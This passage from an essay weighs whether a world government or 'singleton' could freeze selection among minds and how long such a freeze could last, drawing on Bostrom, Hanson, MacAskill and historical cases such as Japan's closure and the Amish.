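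Even perfectly enforced rules would leave selection acting on every trait they allowed. The Amish restrict tools, but their stricter churches still seem to grow faster than the others. A singleton might keep its population conscious by forbidding minds from outsourcing their thinking to hired modules. But the conscious minds most willing to work without rest could still spread, which would bring about Bostrom's other bad outcome. The singleton could make a rule against that too, but each new rule would bring it closer to the fossilised world he wanted to avoid.

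Subsidies for good traits would reduce the need for endless prohibitions. But the singleton would have to measure those traits, and selection would then favour minds that did well on the measure. A test for joy, for example, might reward minds that were good at appearing joyful.

### How long the freeze would have to last

A freeze on selection has limited use if it fails after a few centuries, because the competition can then resume. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would span only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

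Japan's closure lasted about 215 years, counting from the expulsion of the Portuguese in 1639 to the treaty of 1854. If a freeze has the same chance h of failing every year, its chance of lasting T years is

(1 − h)^T.

A freeze with a 1 per cent risk of failing each year has about a 12 per cent chance of lasting 215 years. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, a freeze would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 95,000. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, because the six cases are too few and too famous to give a real failure rate.

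The risk may also change as a freeze gets older. The table shows how much this matters.

| Chance of failure | Chance of lasting 215 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 every year | 12 per cent | Practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 every year | 81 per cent | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 every year | 99.8 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 a year at first, doubling every century | 61 per cent | Practically none |
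| 1 per cent in the first 10 years, 1 per cent in the next 20, 1 per cent in the next 40, and so on | 96 per cent | 90 per cent |

The last row is based on an idea that MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity" in the Forethought essay. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. If the periods keep doubling, ten of them add up to more than 10,000 years. The government therefore doesn't need the means to last forever at the start, as long as it keeps extending its security faster than time passes.

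Robin Hanson expects the risk might instead rise. In *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, he compares governments with large software systems, which become harder to change as their parts grow more dependent on one another. Programmers can tidy such a system for a while, but they almost always end up replacing it. Legal codes also grow more tangled, and empires rise and fall. He also cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues as evidence that premodern states decayed with age. His evidence on companies is mixed, because older firms grow more slowly but do not seem to die at a higher rate.

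The historical cases support neither pattern very strongly. Japan's closure became more likely to fail mainly because foreign ships and weapons improved, and a singleton would not face that problem. The Amish come closest to MacAskill's pattern, since leaving has become harder as life outside has grown less like their own. But this has happened over about a century, under the protection of a much larger state.

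Hanson's examples are mostly organisations run by people who age, quarrel and forget why they made a rule. An AGI enforcer might not have those weaknesses, but it would run on software, one of his main examples of something that decays. The strongest reason to expect the risk to fall is that a singleton could keep improving its security without interruption from rivals. No one knows whether that would outweigh the growing complexity of its rules, and the table shows that the outcome depends almost entirely on this.

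### The case against a permanent freeze

A freeze that is very hard to end would also preserve its makers' mistakes. Hendrycks imagines people developing advanced AI in the 1960s and giving it the values of the time, including widespread racism and hostility to gay people. Today's values probably contain serious errors too. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on older generations dying and younger ones thinking afresh. If so, immortal rulers or carefully designed children could end that progress.

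The spread of farming raises the same difficulty. Hunter-gatherers 10,000 years ago would have had good reasons to ban farming forever if they could, since it made people sicker and hungrier for a long time. But a ban would also have prevented everything that farming later made possible. Assadi leaves open how good or bad a future shaped by competition would be, and warns that trying to prevent such a future might be hopeless or create other serious risks.

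Rivals also help to correct a bad government. According to Bostrom, other states may overtake a badly run country or intervene in it, some of its people may leave, foreign technology may filter in, and foreign success may inspire reform. Most of these happened in Japan between the 1850s and the 1870s. A bad singleton would face none of them because it would have no rivals.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, thinks a world government would worsen the problem of voters who know too little about what their government does. He also stresses that people who dislike their government can sometimes "vote with their feet", but nobody could move away from a world government. Young Amish people who do not want to join the church can find work in the surrounding society, however difficult the move may be, but under a singleton there would be no surrounding society.

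Hanson's objection goes further because he thinks competition is useful. Industries with very few firms tend to innovate much less than those with many different firms, and he fears that a world run by one organisation would have the same problem. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, published on Overcoming Bias, he proposes judging governance by how well it adapts, as well as by whether people like it and whether it achieves its aims. A freeze could please everyone and fully achieve its aims but still adapt badly.

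Incompetence might limit the damage a world government does. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson suggests that a world government would probably over-reach and promise more than it could deliver. But he came to see a competent one with bad values as the most worrying possibility. His example, in the Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt*, is a world government that uses futarchy, a system he proposed in which betting markets predict which policies will best achieve agreed goals. Such a government might avoid collapse and pursue the wrong goals very effectively.

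The people who impose a freeze may also be the wrong people to choose which values it preserves. MacAskill thinks people likely to become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. Even without a dictator, a freeze may benefit only some of the people under it, as guild rules did. If digital minds can suffer or be wronged, a ban on copying would also restrict the minds themselves, and they might have had no say in it.

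Bostrom replies that a singleton could be much milder than these examples. It might be democratic, interfere little in daily life and allow many different societies to exist within it. It could permit new things and step in only when one became dangerous. This would address some of Hanson's worries, because societies and firms inside the singleton could still compete.

Even a singleton with modest aims would need great powers. If a forbidden kind of mind can grow from one in a million to half the population in five months, the singleton has to be able to find it on any computer in the world and act quickly. Its subjects would have to trust it never to use those powers for anything else.

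Bostrom says that a singleton might reduce some risks and increase others, including the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Even if one eventually proved necessary, that would not mean anyone should try to create one now.

The yearly risk of 1 in 95,000 includes repeal by the enforcer as well as sabotage and collapse. The Ming court largely repealed its own freeze in 1567. To give a freeze a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, its makers would have to make repeal almost impossible, even for successors who had good reason to think the freeze was a mistake.
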